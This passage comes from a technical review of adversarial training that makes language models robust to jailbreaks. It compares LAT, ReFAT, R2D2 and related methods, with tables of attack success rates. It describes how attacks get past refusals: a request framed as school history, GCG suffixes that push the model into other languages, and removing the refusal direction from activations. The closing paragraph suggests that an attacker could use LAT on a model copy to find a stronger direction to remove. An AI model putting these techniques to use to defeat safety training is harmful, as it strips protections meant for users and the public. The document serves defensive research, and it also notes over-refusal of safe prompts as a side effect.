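On Llama 3 8B, LAT with embeddings lowered PAIR's success rate from 14.3% under refusal training to 3.3%, and prefilling's from 13.5% to 6.8%. The score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. An untargeted version kept more of the model's knowledge, but prefilling succeeded 37.5% of the time, much more often than under refusal training alone. A plausible reason is that the untargeted attack only has to prevent a refusal, and can do so by making the model produce nonsense. A model can learn to resist such attacks without learning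 to stop after a harmful opening.

Sheshadri and colleagues found prompts by hand that got past even the targeted version, exposing weaknesses that the automatic attacks had missed. One of these prompts presented the request as a question about school history. They also tried combining LAT with R2D2 to cover both text and activations, but training became unstable.

### Choosing a layer

Unlike embedding training, LAT requires choosing which layer to perturb, and both groups found that results depended on this choice. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* offers an explanation based on a layer's intrinsic dimensionality, which is the number of dimensions along which its activations vary across real inputs. A layer's activations may have thousands of coordinates but vary along far fewer dimensions, as a sheet of paper fills only two of the three dimensions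 around it.

Suppose real activations fill a flat region of $k$ dimensions in a space of $d$. If $P$ projects onto that region and $\delta$ is a step of length $\epsilon$ in a random direction, then on average

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert P\delta\rVert_2^2=\epsilon^2\,\frac{k}{d}.$$

When $k/d$ is small, nearly all of the step leaves the region, and the paper links such steps to robustness. The formula is only a rough guide, because an attack follows a gradient and real activations don't fill a flat region.

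Intrinsic dimensionality is low in the earlier layers of image classifiers and of decoders such as Llama 2, and in the later layers of encoders such as BERT. The paper therefore proposes SMAAT, which measures the intrinsic dimensionality of each layer once per model and task, then perturbs the layer where it is lowest. In encoders that layer is a late one, so the gradient passes back through fewer layers and the attack takes 25% to 33% less processor time.

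Casper and colleagues chose an early layer in Llama 2, which fits this account, but their other choices don't. They perturbed a late layer of the image classifier and layer 3 of 24 in the injury classifier, which is an encoder. However, they chose layers to balance robustness and ordinary accuracy, and the best layer for that may not be the best for robustness alone.

More recent evidence on layers comes from He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They turned language models into classifiers and wanted to make LAT cheaper. Their method leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to the activations $h$ at one layer:

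$$\Phi(h)=h+R^\top(Wh+b-Rh).$$

$R$ has only a few rows, so the correction can change $h$ along only a few directions, and the number of trained parameters is at most 0.02% of the model's parameter count. They also ran the training-time attack on a copy of the model with 25% of its MLP neurons removed.

The table shows how often GCG suffixes changed the classifiers' verdicts on film reviews.

| Model | No defence | R2D2 | LAT | CAT | Low-rank LAT |
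|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 58% | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99% | 35% | 10% | 35% | 26% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 97% | 19% | 14% | 19% | 33% |

Here LAT protected models better than R2D2 did, even against GCG, the attack R2D2 trains on. R2D2 might improve with more training, according to He and colleagues, but each R2D2 step on Llama already took 22 times as much computation as a LAT step. The low-rank version needed on average 29.6% less computation than LAT but was less robust on all three models.

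Placing the correction in a late layer of Pythia worked poorly, probably because the attack's effects had already spread through many layers. Correcting only the last token also worked poorly, because attention carries changes at earlier positions forward to the last one. GCG succeeded 61% of the time against this correction, compared with 26% when the correction covered the last 20 tokens. These results are for two-way classification, where an attack only has to change the model's answer, so they may not hold for refusal in a chatbot.

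### Training without the refusal direction

LAT has to search for a perturbation at every training step. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) avoided the search by removing the refusal direction, a perturbation they could calculate directly. They chose it because text attacks seemed to weaken the same direction.

To show this, they collected successful attacks by GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. For each attack they averaged the change $s$ in the activations at the end of the user's turn, and compared it with the refusal direction $r$ at the same layer:

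$$\cos(s,-r)=-\frac{s\cdot r}{\lVert s\rVert_2\,\lVert r\rVert_2}.$$

A value of 1 would mean that the attack moves activations in exactly the opposite direction to refusal. The averages for all four attacks were well above those for a random direction. Yu and colleagues then reset the part of each activation along $r$ to its average for the original harmful requests, but left the adversarial text in place. Almost all the attacks stopped working, and the quality of the model's text did not drop.

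If text attacks and activation attacks weaken the same signal, a model that can refuse without that signal should resist both. But the reset is weaker evidence of a shared signal than it seems. Adding the direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so resetting it to the level of a harmful request might cause a refusal no matter how the text attack works.

Mishra and colleagues found that a text attack moved activations further from those of a steered model. This is compatible with a shared mechanism, because an attack can weaken the refusal direction while changing many others. But it implies that weakening the refusal direction is only part of what a text attack does inside the model.

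Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation. They ranked this direction against 99 random directions of the same length, and refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. Random perturbations are weak attacks, so even beating all 99 wouldn't show that a perturbation is close to the worst possible one.

Their training method, ReFAT, uses the loss

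$$L=-q\log p_\theta(y\mid x,\,H-R)-(1-q)\log p_\theta(y\mid x,\,H)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u),$$

where $H$ is the activations for a harmful request $x$, and $H-R$ is the same activations with the refusal direction removed at every layer. The model has to produce the refusal $y$ without the direction in a fraction $q$ of cases, and the last term trains it on ordinary requests. Since the activations change during training, Yu and colleagues recalculated the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Each example takes about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for CAT.

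### Removing the direction from trained models

Most tests of these methods used text, even when the training perturbed vectors. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, and Yu and colleagues instead removed the refusal direction from models after training. The table shows where each method perturbs a model during training and where researchers have attacked the trained model, including in tests from earlier sections.

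| Method | Perturbed in training | Attacked in tests |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Text | Text, embeddings, activations |
| CAT | Embeddings | Text, embeddings, activations |
| Untargeted embedding training | Embeddings | Text, activations |
| Untargeted LAT | Activations at one layer | Text, activations |
| Targeted LAT | Embeddings and activations at four layers | Text, embeddings, activations, weights |
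| SMAAT | Activations at one layer | Text |
| ReFAT | Activations at every layer, along the refusal direction | Text, activations |
| Low-rank LAT | Activations at one layer | Text, on classifiers only |

Yu and colleagues trained the same three chat models with different methods and attacked each resulting model in the same way. For LAT, they used the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. The activation attack set the activations' component along the refusal direction to its average for harmless requests. The last column shows the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered.

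| Model | Training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| | Refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| | R2D2 | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 90.2% |
| | CAT | 7.4% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% |
| | Targeted LAT | 3.3% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% |
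| | ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 41.1% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| | Refusal training | 13.5% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
| | R2D2 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 44.6% | 80.0% |
| | CAT | 9.7% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% | 83.6% |
| | ReFAT | 5.8% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B | Original | 28.7% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| | Refusal training | 5.1% | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
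| | CAT | 4.4% | 14.9% | 14.8% | 64.4% | 87.9% |
| | ReFAT | 5.2% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 88.7% |

The R2D2 rows come closest to the controlled test that the published R2D2 model lacked, though they measure an activation attack rather than an embedding attack. On Mistral, training on adversarial text lowered the attack's success rate from 70.0% under refusal training to 44.6%. On Llama 3, the rate fell only from 50.8% to 43.9%, a difference of about twice the sampling error for 400 requests. R2D2 had also given Llama 3 little protection against GCG, so there was little to carry over to the activation attack.

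When adversarial training on text works, it therefore seems to give some protection against attacks on activations too. Part of this protection may come from over-refusal, since R2D2 also made both models refuse more of the safe prompts. The attack's net gain on Mistral, counting only requests the model refused without the attack, is 65% with refusal training and 41% with R2D2, so fewer failures on plain requests don't explain the whole difference.

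LAT gave little protection against this activation attack. Removing the direction succeeded on 45.0% of requests to the LAT model, about as often as on R2D2, which was trained only on text. The LAT model was trained on small perturbations at four layers, while the attack changed every layer with no limit on the size of the change. Training on perturbed activations therefore doesn't by itself protect a model against every activation attack.

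The Gemma results are the clearest evidence against a tight link between the two kinds of robustness. Refusal training halved the success rate of removing the refusal direction but hardly affected GCG's. CAT then cut GCG's success rate from 54.7% to 14.9%, yet removing the direction worked more often than it had with refusal training alone. If every text attack worked mainly by weakening the refusal direction, the two rates should have risen and fallen together.

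ReFAT did best by far against removal of the direction, but it trains on that attack. Its low rates under PAIR are more informative, because its training included no rewritten requests. In Yu and colleagues' examples, the ReFAT model sometimes began in a friendly tone when they removed the direction but then refused anyway, so it had evidently learned more than a fixed opening sentence.

GCG still got past ReFAT on Llama 3 in 13.3% of cases. Some of the successful suffixes made the model answer in Italian or in very colloquial English, unlike the instructions that Yu and colleagues used to calculate the direction. They suggest using more varied instructions. The model's XSTest score may slightly overstate its performance, because the training data included 150 other prompts from that benchmark.

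### Whose direction to remove

Abbas and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original chat model with Meta's safety training, one with embedding training, and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They calculated each model's refusal direction at layer 14 from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Then they removed that direction at every layer and position and sent each model 520 harmful requests. A higher refusal rate means more of the protection survived.

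| Model | Refusal rate after removing its own direction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 16.9–23.9% |
| Embedding training | 38.1% | 33.9–42.3% |
| Untargeted LAT | 16.9% | 13.7–20.1% |

Embedding training clearly helped here. LAT did 3.5 percentage points worse than the original, which Abbas and colleagues describe as notably worse, but the intervals for the two models overlap and the difference could be chance. They gave the original no further training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement from embedding training came from the perturbations and how much from extra fine-tuning.

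A model can do badly in this test because its refusals are fragile or because the attacker can find an unusually good direction to remove from its activations. To separate these explanations, Abbas and colleagues tried directions from one model on another. The direction from the LAT model lowered refusal the most on all three models. When they attacked the LAT model with a direction from the original, it held up slightly better than the other models. LAT therefore seems to have produced a more effective direction to remove without making refusal itself more fragile.

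They looked for a cause by subtracting the activations for each harmless instruction from those for its harmful partner. Singular value decomposition splits the variation in these differences into separate directions. If the $k$th has singular value $\sigma_k$, its share of the total is

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

The first two directions accounted for 74% of the total in the LAT model, 54% in the original and 49% in the model with embedding training. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT concentrates refusal, so a single direction approximates it better. But most of the increase over the original came from the second direction, which rose from about 5% to 20%, while the first rose only from 49% to 54%. An attack that removes both directions might work even better on the LAT model.

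The study covers one older model and a version of LAT that differs from the one by Sheshadri and colleagues. It also counts refusals instead of harmful answers, so the models may have answered some requests with nonsense. Swapping directions between models still matters for anyone who tests an open-weight model, because an attacker can remove whichever direction works best. The 38.1% refusal rate after embedding training overstates that model's protection, since removing the LAT model's direction lowered the rate further. An attacker could apply LAT to a copy of an open-weight model to find a better direction to remove from the original.
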